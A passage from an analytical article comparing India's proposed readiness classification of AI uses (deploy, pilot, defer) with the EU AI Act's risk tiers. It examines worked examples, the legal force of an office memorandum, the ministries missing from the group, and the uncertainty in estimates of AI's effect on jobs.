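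Supporters reply that every law has borderline cases, and that courts and guidance settle them over time. In South Korea, a firm can get a quicker answer by asking the science ministry whether its system counts as high-impact. That helps firms that want to comply, but to find those that don't, regulators would have to inspect some of the systems providers have placed in the lower tier.

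## Where readiness and risk give different answers

Officials assign a readiness class by judging whether the country can yet use AI well for a given purpose, so the class should change as the country collects data, trains staff or creates jobs. A risk tier sets out what anyone who uses AI for that purpose must do, and it changes only when someone amends the law.

The EU's risk tiers don't depend on national capacity. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the class of a system on the Annex III list depends on the purpose its developer intends and is the same in every member state. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk in both Denmark and Bulgaria, however well recruiters in either country can use it. A developer can't lower the class just by adding a human reviewer. In India's scheme, a trained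 reviewer might move a use from "pilot" to "deploy".

The two schemes also treat missing rules in opposite ways. When technical standards ran late, EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties and let firms keep using the AI. Under MeitY's order, a gap in the law counts against the use, so the use would wait until the gap was filled. That would protect people better in the meantime, if firms respected the label.

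### Six uses under both schemes

The table classifies six uses under both schemes. The EU column follows the text of the Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The author filled in the Indian column by applying the four readiness tests, so it is not an official result. The lowest of the four scores decides each label.

| Use | EU class | Indian label (author's application) | Reason for the Indian label |
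|---|---|---|---|
| CV screening | High-risk: Annex III, point 4(a) | Pilot | Employers have the data and the staff, but the law on biased hiring has gaps |
| Credit scoring | High-risk: Annex III, point 5(b) | Deploy, for people with a credit history | Lenders have repayment records, trained staff and a strong regulator, and few jobs are at stake |
| Emotion recognition at work | Banned: Article 5(1)(f), except for medical or safety reasons | Deploy, on a literal reading | Recordings are plentiful, supervisors can use the software, no law specifically forbids it, and it displaces few people |
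| Call-centre agents | Transparency duty: Article 50 | Defer | Many displaced workers might have no similar job to move to |
| Farm advice by voice | Transparency duty: Article 50 | Deploy in Hindi, pilot in Odia | The software mishears Odia far more often |
| X-ray reading | High-risk: Article 6(1) and Annex I | Pilot | Few clinics have staff who can catch its mistakes |

The law firm Osborne Clarke points out that X-ray software is high-risk because of medical device law, which is listed in Annex I of the EU AI Act. EU law sorts medical devices into classes from I to III. According to MedDeviceGuide's *EU AI Act high risk classification guidelines medical device guide*, software that interprets scans is high-risk if it is in class IIa or above, because an outside body then has to review it.

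Credit scoring could be "high-risk" under the EU's scheme and "deploy" under India's without contradiction. The European Commission stresses that classing a use as high-risk does not prohibit it, and presents the safeguards as a way to encourage people to adopt AI in sensitive areas. An Indian lender could have a "deploy" label and still owe a rejected applicant an explanation, but lenders might mistake the label for proof that the software is safe. The schemes do conflict over emotion recognition, which the EU bans and India might approve, and call-centre agents, which the EU barely regulates and India might delay.

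Small changes to a use can alter its EU risk class. Credit scoring is high-risk for a mortgage but not for a premium credit card or a holiday loan, which the European Commission doesn't consider essential. Software that scores a small business using only its business data isn't high-risk either. That distinction would be hard to apply in India, where street vendors often don't separate business money from household money.

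The EU bans the use of software to read workers' emotions, but allows its use on customers as a regulated, high-risk application. If software judged the mood of both people on a call between a worker and a customer, its use on the worker would be illegal.

### Ready but harmful

A strict scorer could keep emotion recognition out of "deploy" by giving it a failing score for data. The European Commission describes serious concerns about the technology's scientific basis, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. Software trained mostly on American voices could easily mistake a Tamil speaker's ordinary tone for anger.

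The resulting "defer" label would be a good outcome, but it would rest on a shortage of Indian recordings, which developers could fix. Once they had collected enough to make the software accurate, the use would pass, and supervisors could reliably tell when call-centre workers were bored, upset or annoyed with their boss. The use would be more intrusive because of the same data that made the country readier for it.

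Readiness and risk also give different answers for face recognition by the police. Suppose a city's cameras compare a million faces a day with a watch list, and 50 people on the list walk past. If the software spots 45 of them and wrongly matches one in every thousand other people, officers get about 1,045 alerts a day, and only 4% are right. Few police forces could check that many, so the use would probably fail the skills test. If better software cut the false matches to one in ten thousand, officers would get about 145 alerts a day, and about 31% would be right. The city would be much readier, and fewer innocent people would be stopped. But the police could also use the better software to follow people who had done nothing wrong, such as the organisers of a protest.

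The labour test does not help here, because intrusive uses often perform tasks that were previously too expensive to do, and so displace hardly any workers.

### Low-risk but disruptive

The main EU duty for an automated call-centre agent is to make sure callers know they are dealing with AI. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) covers this among other transparency duties. Disclosure helps callers but not the workers the agent replaces. Automating a job is also not on the EU's list of high-risk uses, which the European Commission describes as exhaustive.

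The EU's rules for classifying AI as high-risk produce some odd results. In one example from the European Commission's online guide, a tutoring platform uses AI to suspend tutors whose score stays below 4 out of 5 for three weeks. The system is high-risk because "termination" includes any decision that deprives someone of continued work. Yet if the platform replaced all its tutors with a chatbot, their loss of work would not make the chatbot high-risk, though the way it assessed pupils might.

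A defender of the EU could reply that an AI law is the wrong place to deal with redundancies. European employers planning mass redundancies for any reason already have to consult workers' representatives and notify the authorities. Many of the workers would also get unemployment benefits.

India has fewer other safeguards than the EU for workers whom AI might displace. Its rule that large employers need government permission for lay-offs covers factories, mines and plantations, but not call centres. So India has a better reason to consider jobs when it sorts AI uses. Still, a "defer" label is a crude way to protect workers. Better redundancy pay would help people who lose their jobs for any reason, and officials wouldn't have to predict which software will displace them.

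### Whether the law test could protect rights

The order contains no test of harm, but AIGEG could consider some rights under "legal frameworks". How much protection this gave would depend on how the group interpreted the phrase.

On the narrowest reading, officials would ask only whether a use is lawful. Emotion recognition at work would probably pass, because the Digital Personal Data Protection Act lets employers process staff data for employment purposes without consent, and no Indian statute deals with emotion recognition specifically. Police surveillance could pass too, because the act lets the central government exempt state agencies on grounds such as security and public order.

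A more careful reading would include constitutional law. In 2017 India's Supreme Court held that privacy is a fundamental right. The state can intrude on it only under a law, for a legitimate purpose and in proportion to that purpose. An official applying this test to the city's cameras would have to ask which statute authorises them and whether the police could catch the same 45 people in a less intrusive way. The test could block some government uses, but it would limit private employers less because people mainly enforce constitutional rights against the state.

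On the broadest reading, a use would pass the law test only if the law protected people well enough. It would fail if the people it affected had no right to an explanation, an appeal or compensation. This reading fits the order's wording reasonably well, since a country without such protections arguably lacks the legal framework for the use. It would also make the test a modest form of risk assessment.

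Even then, the test would be only as good as the statutes it relies on. If Parliament passed a law that authorised live face recognition with few safeguards, officials following the first reading would raise the score from 1 to 3, even though the use would be just as intrusive. A government that wanted to deploy it could therefore make the country count as ready by passing such a law.

The data test could also protect rights if AIGEG required developers to have the data to check for bias. A developer has to know which applicants are Dalits (people from castes once treated as "untouchable") to find out whether its CV software rejects them more often. Employers rarely record caste, and many applicants would be reluctant to reveal it. The EU faced a similar difficulty, and its 2026 amendments let more developers use sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, where strictly necessary and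 under safeguards, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). In India, requiring this data would probably keep most CV software at "pilot" longer than the law test would.

### The uses the Survey wanted to restrict

The Survey deals with dangerous uses separately from the readiness sort. In paragraph 14.88 it lists some whose restriction "can be considered non-negotiable", whether companies or the government use them. The list closely resembles Article 5 of the EU's AI Act but has almost none of that article's qualifications. The table compares the two, using the text of Article 5 on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

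| On the Survey's list | What Article 5 bans | What the EU still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive policing | Predicting a person's crimes from a profile or personality traits alone | Predicting which streets will have burglaries |
| Facial recognition | Indiscriminately collecting faces for databases; most live identification by police in public | Unlocking a phone; searching recorded footage for a suspect (high-risk) |
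| Exploiting psychological vulnerabilities | Exploiting age, disability or social and economic situation, where significant harm is likely | Exploiting other weaknesses, such as grief, unless another ban applies |
| Inferring emotions | Doing so at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons | Judging a customer's mood from their voice (high-risk) |
| Classifying people by behaviour or personality | Scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment | Scoring credit from repayment history (high-risk) |

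Read literally, the Survey's list would restrict far more than the EU does. It would cover credit scoring, since repaying a loan is behaviour. It would also cover the face checks that Indian pensioners can use to prove they are still alive, which save frail people a trip to an office. The EU excludes these checks from its high-risk class because the software only confirms that someone is who they claim to be, and doesn't pick them out of a crowd.

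The Survey was probably meant to name areas that need rules, not to draft the rules. The qualifications in Article 5 show how much drafting remains. Each also creates a loophole, and some of these would matter more in India than in the EU. For instance, the ban on exploiting vulnerable people applies only when "significant harm" is likely, and a loss that is small for a European borrower could equal a month's food budget for an Indian one.

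The Survey's list also has gaps. It ends with "among others" but doesn't mention software that infers someone's religion or politics from their face, which Article 5 bans, or software that makes fake intimate images, which the EU banned this month. Neither list mentions caste. Software could often guess an Indian person's caste from their surname and home village, and Article 5's ban on sorting people into sensitive groups wouldn't cover this because it applies only to biometric data.

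The Survey is also inconsistent about timing. It says in paragraph 14.88 that the AI Safety Institute has to be "quick to establish rules" on these uses, but the phased roadmap at the end of the chapter leaves clear boundaries for high-risk applications until the medium term, after a period of experiments and coordination. If India followed the roadmap, officials could give out "deploy" labels for years before anyone decided what to forbid.

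AIGEG must study emerging risks, and its study could produce a list like the one the ministry left out of the order. But the group is not required to finish the study before it starts sorting AI uses.

### Combining the two schemes

In India, the Survey comes closest to a published plan for combining the schemes. It assigned its proposed economic council both the readiness sort and strict ethical limits, but didn't explain how to apply them together. ACT, the trade body for small developers, later asked AIGEG to consider both readiness and risk, but it didn't propose a procedure either.

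The US government already pursues both aims in its own agencies. Vought's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the White House memorandum that defined high-impact AI, also required each agency to write an AI strategy, according to AGORA's *Memo 25-21*. One weakness is that an agency's chief AI officer is supposed to promote AI but can also exempt a system from the safeguards, a conflict much like AIGEG's.

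India could combine the schemes by screening for harm first and then sorting what passes by readiness:

1. Officials ask whether a use would be unacceptable even if the software worked perfectly. If so, it goes on a list of restricted uses.
2. For every other use, they set duties according to how much harm a failure could do.
3. They sort these uses into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", and demand stronger evidence where a failure would be worse.

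The first step's question separates harms that better software would reduce from harms it would increase. Software that reads X-rays would greatly help patients if it were perfect. Its dangers come from mistakes, so officials can deal with them through training, testing and pilots. Software that reads emotions would become more oppressive as it improved, so no amount of readiness would justify it. It shouldn't be labelled "defer" either, because that would invite firms to keep developing it for later.

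Job losses don't fit neatly into either group. Better call-centre software displaces more people, which makes it seem similar to surveillance. But the harm depends on whether those people can find other work, and that can change within a few years. So it makes sense to leave job losses to the third step, where a use can move up as new work appears.

The order of the steps matters. Suppose AIGEG instead added harm as a fifth score and averaged all five, keeping 2.25 out of 3 as the threshold for "deploy". A surveillance system that scored 3 on all four readiness tests and 0 on harm would average 2.4 and qualify for "deploy". If officials screened for harm first, strong readiness could not make up for an unacceptable use.

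Of the six uses in the first table, only emotion recognition at work would fail the screen. Credit scoring would keep its "deploy" label, but lenders would have to check for bias and explain refusals. CV screening and X-ray reading would stay at "pilot" with similar duties. Call-centre agents would stay at "defer" even though their use involves few duties to callers.

India couldn't simply copy the EU's tiers for the second step. Annex III doesn't list farm advice, for example, yet a farmer who follows wrong advice about pesticide could poison his family or lose a season's income. Officials might let a chatbot answer questions about the weather and market prices straight away, but have an agronomist check its advice on pesticide doses until a pilot showed it was reliable.

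Supporters of fast adoption would object that firms would face two sets of checks instead of one. The burden could be fairly small if the restricted list were short and precise and the second step required almost nothing for most uses. A developer that already has documents for the EU market could reuse many of them. Officials would have to update the list as reports of new harms came in.

AIGEG can begin the third step under its existing order, but a reliable ban would need a law. The IT ministry's delayed consultation paper on AI is an obvious place to propose one. According to Business Today's *‘Time has come’* (2026), deepfakes would be a key focus of the paper, and Vaishnaw said when he announced it in October that it would put safety first. If Parliament then banned certain uses, they would also fail the law test, so AIGEG could not label them "deploy" by mistake.

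## Whether the classification can bind anyone

AIGEG can start assigning labels now, but nobody would break a law by using a system it had marked "defer". MeitY issued the order with the IT minister's approval, but did not require anyone to follow the labels and set no penalty for ignoring them. Any effect will have to come through bodies with their own powers, such as the finance ministry, the sector regulators and Parliament.

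### What an office memorandum can do

The order is an office memorandum, a routine written communication within the Indian government. The Government of India's *CSMOP 2022 Sixteenth Edition* (2022), the staff manual for central ministries, says that officials generally use memoranda to tell other departments about decisions and to exchange information. Ministries publish statutory rules as notifications in the official gazette, where they can also announce important policies and appoint committees by resolution. The IT ministry could have created AIGEG by resolution, which would have made the group more visible but no more powerful. Instead it sent a memorandum to the group's members and a few of its own offices.

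A memorandum can bind people inside government. In a 1988 case about civil service promotions, which Indian Kanoon reproduces, India's Supreme Court treated a memorandum as valid and binding on everyone concerned, provided it didn't conflict with formal rules.

In a later case, the Supreme Court of India (2022) held that a statutory corporation's regulations prevailed over a conflicting health ministry memorandum. Twenty-three doctors who taught at a hospital in Bengaluru wanted promotion after two years, as the memorandum allowed, but the regulations of the corporation that employed them required at least four. The court held that the memorandum would have no force of law at the corporation until it amended its regulations. AIGEG would be in a similar position to the ministry if it deferred a banking use that the Reserve Bank's rules allowed.

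The April order requires AIGEG to classify uses, but it doesn't require anyone, including other ministries, to act on the results. The table shows who could ignore a "defer" label today and what could change that.

| Who | Effect of "defer" today | What could make it binding |
|---|---|---|
| Other central ministries | Advice | A Cabinet decision or new purchasing rules |
| State governments | Advice | Conditions on central money, or a law |
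| Regulators set up by statute | Advice | Their own rules, or a change to their statutes |
| Private firms | None in law | A contract, a regulator's rule or a law |

States run many of the services where officials want to use AI first. The constitution gives them power over public health and farming, and they share power over education with the central government. In these fields, the central government generally can't give states orders unless a law authorizes it to. If Maharashtra wanted to expand a farm-advice chatbot that AIGEG had deferred, AIGEG could object but couldn't stop the expansion.

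A memorandum also cannot bind regulators. Under the manual, ministries should write to statutory bodies, such as the telecoms and securities regulators, by letter and "in no case" by office memorandum. This rule is partly etiquette, but it also reflects that these bodies get their powers from Parliament.

Private firms have the strongest protection. The constitution guarantees the right to carry on a business, and the government can restrict that right only through a law, not a memorandum. The IT ministry ran into this problem in March 2024, when it issued an advisory telling online platforms to get its permission before releasing unreliable or under-tested AI models. Lawyers questioned its legal basis, start-ups protested, and two weeks later the ministry replaced it with a version that dropped the permission requirement.

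A "deploy" label wouldn't give a firm any rights either. In the doctors' case, the court quoted an earlier ruling that administrative instructions "cannot confer a right" if officials have good reasons for not carrying them out. A start-up whose X-ray software got the label couldn't insist that a state buy it, and would still be liable if the software harmed a patient.

### Buying, funding and data

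The government can do much more as a customer. The Economic Survey 2025-26 argues that the state's "most effective lever lies in access" to things like public contracts, government datasets and national AI programmes. The government can set the conditions for that access without passing a law.

Purchasing rules are probably the strongest of these levers, and a memorandum has changed them before. In July 2020 the finance ministry's Department of Expenditure issued one requiring bidders from countries that share a land border with India, including China, to register before competing for public contracts. The central government also wrote to the states, citing its constitutional power to direct them, and told them to apply the rule to their own purchases. The memorandum had real effects because it came from the department that writes the purchasing rules. That department has no seat on AIGEG,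 although the Department of Economic Affairs, in the same ministry, does.

The government plans to draw up a list of approved companies that can bid for AI projects in central and state departments, according to Aryan's *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (2026). The list is meant to keep the use of AI safe and well defined. Officials could write AIGEG's labels into the list's terms, so that departments would buy "deploy" uses normally, buy "pilot" uses only with an evaluation, and not buy "defer" uses at all.

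Funding and computing power give the government less control. The IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme, has a budget of ₹10,372 crore, or about 104 billion rupees. It supports 20 models from 12 start-ups, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026). Aryan reports that the government has also promised guaranteed use of specialised AI chips for up to five years and proposed adding another 10,000. But a language model can serve thousands of uses, and its developer doesn't control most of them. The mission could stop a start-up from selling its model for a deferred use, but the customer could buy an American or Chinese model instead.

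The government could partly enforce the classification through its control of official datasets. A farm-advice service may need official records of soils, crop prices or pest outbreaks, and the government could license them only for uses labelled "deploy" or "pilot". This condition would be hard to enforce once a developer had copied the data. It would work better for data that changes every day, because officials could stop providing updates.

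These levers affect only firms that want something from the state. Suppose an outsourcing company earns ₹200 million a year in profit from government contracts and could save ₹50 million a year by automating its private call centre. If it had to follow AIGEG's labels in all its work to stay eligible for the contracts, it would put off automating. A rival with no government work would automate, cut its prices and perhaps take the company's private customers. The workers might then lose their jobs anyway, and the company would be worse off for having followed the labels.

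The state also controls several large banks and the country's biggest life insurer, which employ many of the office workers whom AI could displace. As the main shareholder, it could press them to respect a "defer" label without a new rule. Vaishnaw could go further in the railways ministry, which he also runs and which employs more than a million people.

### A preference for Indian models

In November the government considered using its purchasing power to favour Indian-made AI. Officials told Business Standard that it was likely to push for such AI in critical state-run sectors such as defence and aerospace. It might ask critical central and state government departments to avoid the most advanced foreign models and agents completely. The defence sector was already developing systems cut off from outside networks, and officials had asked it to look for ways to use models from the IndiaAI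 Mission.

Such a rule would sort AI by where it comes from, regardless of how ready the country is or how much harm the use could do. Security is a reasonable motive, since a foreign supplier could cut off access or its government could order it to. But switching to a worse model could make a use less ready. An official said some Indian models had reached up to 80% of the capacity of the leading ones, but the article cites no test for the figure, and an average could hide large differences between tasks.

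Farm advice illustrates the problem, although the proposal covers only critical sectors and may never apply to it. In a test by Chandrashekar and colleagues, Microsoft's system handled Odia crop and pest names better than Sarvam's, so a service that had to use Sarvam's might have deserved a lower label. AIGEG would therefore need to score a use with the models that departments are allowed to buy. Sarvam did best overall in a later test, so the gap may have closed.

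The proposal also shows how much the government can do without Parliament when it uses the software itself. It could apply a "defer" label to defence in the same way, but not to a private bank.

### What a regulator could do

The Reserve Bank of India is the obvious body to make the classification binding on a private bank. It had begun to set out the risks of AI by 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). In August 2025 a committee it had appointed published a framework for AI in finance, from which the Guidelines took their seven principles. The framework makes 26 recommendations, including that lenders adopt a board-approved AI policy. These are not binding, but the Reserve Bank can turn such recommendations into directions that banks must follow under the Banking Regulation Act of 1949.

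In April 2024 the Reserve Bank of India found serious weaknesses in the computer systems of Kotak Mahindra Bank, one of the country's largest private banks, and ordered it to stop signing up customers online and issuing new credit cards. The restrictions lasted about ten months. If the Reserve Bank adopted AIGEG's labels, it could issue an equally binding order to stop banks from using a system labelled "defer".

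The securities regulator already has a binding AI rule. Since February 2025, the firms it supervises, such as stockbrokers, have been responsible for the output of any AI tools they use, including tools bought from other companies. This clear responsibility would help their AI uses pass AIGEG's law test, but the rule doesn't set when firms can start using a tool.

A financial regulator would find it much harder to enforce a label based on jobs. The 1949 act lets the Reserve Bank issue directions to serve the public interest or banking policy, or to protect depositors and the proper management of banks. "Public interest" might cover mass unemployment, but a bank could argue that Parliament gave the regulator these powers to keep banks sound. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down a Reserve Bank order that had stopped banks from serving cryptocurrency businesses. The court accepted that the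 regulator had the power to act, but found the measure disproportionate, partly because the regulator couldn't show that the firms it supervised had suffered any harm. A direction requiring banks to keep human call-centre staff would probably need good evidence too.

India has treated medical software as a medical device since 2020, so the drug regulator, which is part of the health ministry, can keep unlicensed X-ray software off the market. But hiring software and call centres that serve foreign clients have no dedicated regulator. If AIGEG relied on regulators, its labels would have force in banks and hospitals but almost none in recruitment agencies.

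Regulators' cooperation may depend on how AIGEG treats them. Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy* describes the Guidelines' proposal for a body that would align regulators with ministries and advisory bodies. But regulators have no seat on the group, and a regulator that had no part in choosing a label has little reason to defend it in court.

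### The missing ministries

The group has the same problem inside government. Its ten members come mainly from technology, economic policy and security. Most of the ministries that would have to supply the evidence for a label, or apply it, are not represented.

| Matter | Ministry without a seat | What it could bring |
|---|---|---|
| Skills test | Skill development | Public training institutes and their enrolment records |
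| Law test | Law and justice | Legal advice to ministries and the drafting of bills |
| Labour adjustment | Labour | A national jobs portal and a register of informal workers |
| X-ray software | Health | Licensing of medical devices |
| Farm advice | Agriculture | Links to farmers and the national advice service |
| Classroom tools | Education | Funding for state schools |

The law ministry's absence from AIGEG matters because AIGEG has to judge whether legal frameworks are ready and recommend amendments. The labour ministry's absence matters even more, since pacing AI only makes sense if someone helps workers move into other jobs. Without that ministry, AIGEG could defer a use because workers had not adjusted, and have no member responsible for helping them adjust.

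The staff manual offers some ways round this. One ministry can ask another for its views by a fixed date and, if the rules don't require the other's agreement, go ahead without an answer. The IT ministry could send the health ministry a proposed label for X-ray software, hear nothing and publish it, but the health ministry could then ignore the label when it licensed devices. AIGEG has no power to settle a deadlock between ministries. Under the manual, they are to take it to the Committee of Secretaries, headed by the country's top civil servant, or to their ministers.

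Meetings would work better. The manual advises ministries to send people who can make decisions on their behalf, circulate an agenda beforehand and record who will do what. AIGEG could invite the labour secretary whenever it discussed a use that threatened many jobs. The order has no clause on co-option (adding members by invitation), but it doesn't bar guests. However, guests attend only when the chair invites them, and the chair might prefer not to do so in awkward cases.

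Adding the missing ministries is the better remedy and also a simple one, since the IT minister approved the group's membership in a two-page memorandum and could approve another. Six more members would make the group slower, so AIGEG might instead give permanent seats to the labour and law ministries and bring in the others for AI uses in their own fields.

MeitY didn't provide for co-opting members to TPEC either, but TPEC could fill some of the gaps in knowledge by asking labour economists, doctors or farm scientists for written advice. That advice wouldn't commit a ministry to anything. If TPEC found that 20,000 call-centre workers needed retraining, the skill development ministry would still have to find the training places and the money.

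### The planned law

Officials have talked about stronger powers almost since the group began. In April, they described to Aryan a single legal framework that would apply to every company that operates or offers AI tools in India. The Survey had recommended instead that the government build coordination first and "binding policy leverage last", and that it rely on sector regulators rather than a single omnibus law to oversee AI.

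On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. Aryan reports that it would cover safety, a "human-first" approach, skilling and inclusion, and form the basis for regulation. According to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026), the minister said that industry would have to take the main responsibility for managing the risks. He also said that legislation wouldn't be enough without technical measures. Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026) calls this a "techno-legal" framework.

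He was firmer on 23 October, saying that AI's risks now justified a law. This was a clear change from the government's position the previous December. According to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026), he mentioned banking, insurance and manufacturing among the industries adopting AI quickly, but didn't say what duties they might face. He also replaced his one-month deadline with "coming weeks".

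By 6 December the paper was about a month late. Hindustan Times linked the delay to worldwide concern about AI and encryption. The ministry attributed it to the progress of advanced AI models, which is plausible, since a paper written in October could already be out of date. The ministry's explanation may also mean that the law will focus on what the most powerful models can do, while AIGEG has to classify how people use them.

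Neither IANS nor EconoTimes connects the paper to the three-way sort. The closest link is Vaishnaw's promise that the paper would deal with skills training and make sure AI leaves no one behind. Those aims overlap with two of the readiness tests, but a government can pay for training without delaying any use of AI.

To make the labels binding, a law would have to define a use case, say who classifies it and on what evidence, set out what firms can do under each label, and provide for penalties and appeals. Parliament couldn't simply tell firms to obey AIGEG, because Indian courts don't let it hand over basic policy choices without guidance. It would probably have to write the readiness tests into the statute and say how much weight jobs should carry, which the ministry avoided doing in April.

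A new statute could take years. A government expert committee published a draft data protection bill in July 2018, Parliament passed an act in August 2023, and the ministry issued detailed rules in November 2025. Rules under an existing act are much quicker. The binding rules on deepfakes took about four months from draft to enforcement. The Carnegie Endowment found that in 2024 the IT ministry was considering amendments to the Information Technology Act for the same reason. But that act mostly covers online services and electronic records, so it would be an awkward basis for deciding when a hospital or an insurer can start using AI.

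If the aim is to protect jobs, a more familiar tool is the rule requiring government permission for lay-offs, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1992. If Parliament extended a version of it to call centres, officials would have the power to slow job losses without having to classify software. But this would revive the kind of licensing that both the Survey and the Guidelines try to avoid, and firms might respond by hiring fewer people.

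## Whether effects on jobs can be judged in advance

To score labour adjustment, AIGEG has to estimate how many workers an AI use would displace. Its roadmap also has to cover which jobs AI will affect, where they are, and whether AI will automate or augment them. Researchers are fairly good at identifying the office work that AI can do, but much worse at predicting how many people will lose their jobs, or when.

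### How an exposure score works

Most forecasts start with an exposure score, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, developed a widely used one with a Polish research institute. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026), in *Disruption without Dividend*, applied it to 135 countries. The method has four steps:

1. List the tasks in each occupation. The ILO used nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's official classification of jobs.
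2. Score each task by how feasible it would be to automate with generative AI. The scores draw on a survey of 1,640 workers, expert reviews and AI models.
3. For each occupation, calculate the average score and how much the scores vary between tasks.
4. Count how many people in a country work in each occupation.

Variation in scores across a job's tasks helps to separate automation from augmentation. AI could do nearly all of a job in which every task scores high, but a job with a mix of high and low scores would probably still need a worker for the low-scoring tasks. The table shows this for an invented country.

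| Invented occupation | Task scores (0 to 1) | Average | Standard deviation | Likely effect | Share of workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-entry clerk | 0.7, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.05 | Automation | 4% |
| Shop manager | 0.8, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.30 | Augmentation | 16% |
| Farm labourer | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.00 | Little change | 80% |

Here, 4% of workers are at risk of automation. If 14% of workers were clerks, 14% would be at risk from the same software. Rich countries are more exposed mainly because more of their people work in offices.

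The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* compares six exposure measures and finds correlations of 0.55 to 0.91 between them. This agreement is only modest evidence that the measures are accurate, because researchers who use similar methods can make the same mistakes.

### Why exposure is not job loss

An exposure score measures what AI could do, not whether anyone uses it. According to the World Bank, internet users in high-income countries are 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as those in low-income countries, although exposure is only three times as high.

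Wages partly explain the difference. If software that does a clerk's job costs $5,000 a year, a firm has good reason to replace a clerk who earns $35,000, but not one who earns $3,000. Low pay protects some Indian jobs for now, but that protection will weaken as software gets cheaper.

The effect on jobs also depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall. In a study the World Bank cites, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that customer support agents got through 15% more work with an AI assistant. If the number of calls stayed the same, a firm would need about 13% fewer agents (1 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 0.87). If cheaper service led to 25% more calls, it would need about 9% more agents (1.25 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 1.09). The exposure score is the same in both cases.

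Exposure scores have some predictive value. Gmyrek and colleagues cite American research in which demand for labour fell in occupations with high average exposure and rose where exposure varied more between tasks. After ChatGPT's release, demand also fell sharply for some easily replaced freelance work, such as writing and translation. AIGEG could reasonably use the scores to decide which occupations to watch, but not to predict how many jobs each would lose.

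### Estimates for India

On 8 October 2026 Neelkanth Mishra, an executive director of the World Bank Group, said that "slightly above 4 per cent" of Indian jobs were at risk of disruption from AI, according to the Times of Oman's *Only 4% of Indian jobs at risk from AI disruption* (2026). He put the share in the mid-teens for most developed economies. His figure for India is close to the World Bank's average for all low- and middle-income countries, where generative AI could automate about 4.5% of existing jobs and complement another 16.2%.

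The 4% is the share of jobs that AI could largely automate, by no particular date. It is not a forecast that 4% of workers will lose their jobs. The Malayalam newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) misread the figure even more seriously, reporting in its headline that AI had already affected 4% of jobs.

Even so, 4% of a workforce of more than 600 million is about 24 million people. Many have jobs that Indian families hope their children will get. Gmyrek and colleagues warn that in poorer countries the office jobs most at risk make up a disproportionate share of good, skilled work.

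Applying the ILO's scores to India's official labour force survey for 2023–24 puts 2.9% of workers in jobs with high automation potential and 20.2% in jobs that AI could augment. The 2.9% figure is lower than the 4% estimate, a difference of roughly seven million people.

Both figures could be too high. Gmyrek and colleagues used skills surveys from 46 countries to show that workers in developing countries do far fewer of the analytical tasks that suit generative AI, even in occupations with high exposure scores. The ILO scored the tasks of a Polish accountant, but an accountant in a small Indian town may spend much of the day collecting paper receipts and visiting the tax office.

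The benefits may also arrive later than the losses. Across the countries studied, about 15% of workers whose jobs AI could augment had no internet access. Those whose jobs it could automate were mostly online already, even in poor countries. India could therefore lose some clerical jobs before many of its shopkeepers gain anything from AI.

NITI Aayog published a more worrying estimate in October 2025, in its *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy*. It warned that employment in technology services could fall from 7.5–8 million in 2023 to 6 million by 2031 if India did not adapt, but that the right policies could create up to 4 million new jobs. These are scenarios, and the outcome depends on what the government and firms do. They are a good reason to invest in training, but AIGEG can't use them to predict how a particular AI use would affect employment.

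The V. V. Giri National Labour Institute, the labour ministry's research body, doesn't forecast job losses in its main presentation on AI and jobs, *Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on World of Work*. The presentation draws on existing literature and includes an estimate that AI could automate 24% of tasks across industries. This is compatible with the 4% figure, because AI could do a quarter of the tasks in every job without being able to do any whole job. The institute also analysed a survey of 4,087 people in India's technology community, but that survey measured whether they saw AI as a threat, not whether anyone had lost a job to it.

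### The Survey's own model

In the Economic Survey 2025-26, the finance ministry's economists looked instead for changes that had already happened. They used American data because the United States adopted AI early. Their model covers the period from March 2016 to July 2025 and non-supervisory workers in professional, business and information services, where exposure to AI is high.

The model relates employment to wages, interest rates, consumer prices and total economic output. It lets the relationship between employment and output change after December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release. The estimated long-run change is −0.938 for the exposed services and −0.00795, practically zero, for the rest of the private sector.

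After 2022, economic growth came with fewer new jobs in the exposed services than before. The model appears to use logarithms, given the size of the numbers. If so, for each 1% of growth in the economy, employment in these services grew by about 0.94 percentage points less than it would have under the old pattern.

This decline could be large, though the economists call it marginal. They left out the estimate for the earlier period, so readers can't tell how much employment still grows with output. If 1% more output used to bring 1.2% more jobs, it would now bring about 0.3%, but if it used to bring 0.9%, it would now bring none.

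They also found a positive coefficient of 9.409 for the later period and suggested that firms may have been hiring people to bring in new systems. This interpretation is doubtful because the two coefficients have to be interpreted together. Assuming the model measures output in billions of dollars, the combined effect on employment is 9.409 − 0.938 × ln(output). Employment at American output levels would then be roughly 2% above the old pattern at the end of 2022 and 4% below it by mid-2025. So the model fits a short period of extra hiring followed by a shortfall.

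The Survey says its result is evidence of a structural change, not a test of whether AI caused it. Another plausible cause is that many American technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and were cutting staff by late 2022. A shift in growth to other industries would also weaken the link, even if nobody used AI, because the model uses the output of the whole economy. Each of the Survey's two results tables also contains one negative standard error, which is impossible, so someone should check the results before AIGEG relies on them.

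### Young workers in the United States

The Survey supports its reassuring view of the near term partly with a study of American payrolls. It calls the difference in job prospects between occupations with high and low exposure to AI "minor", which is roughly true for workers of all ages overall, but it leaves out the study's main finding.

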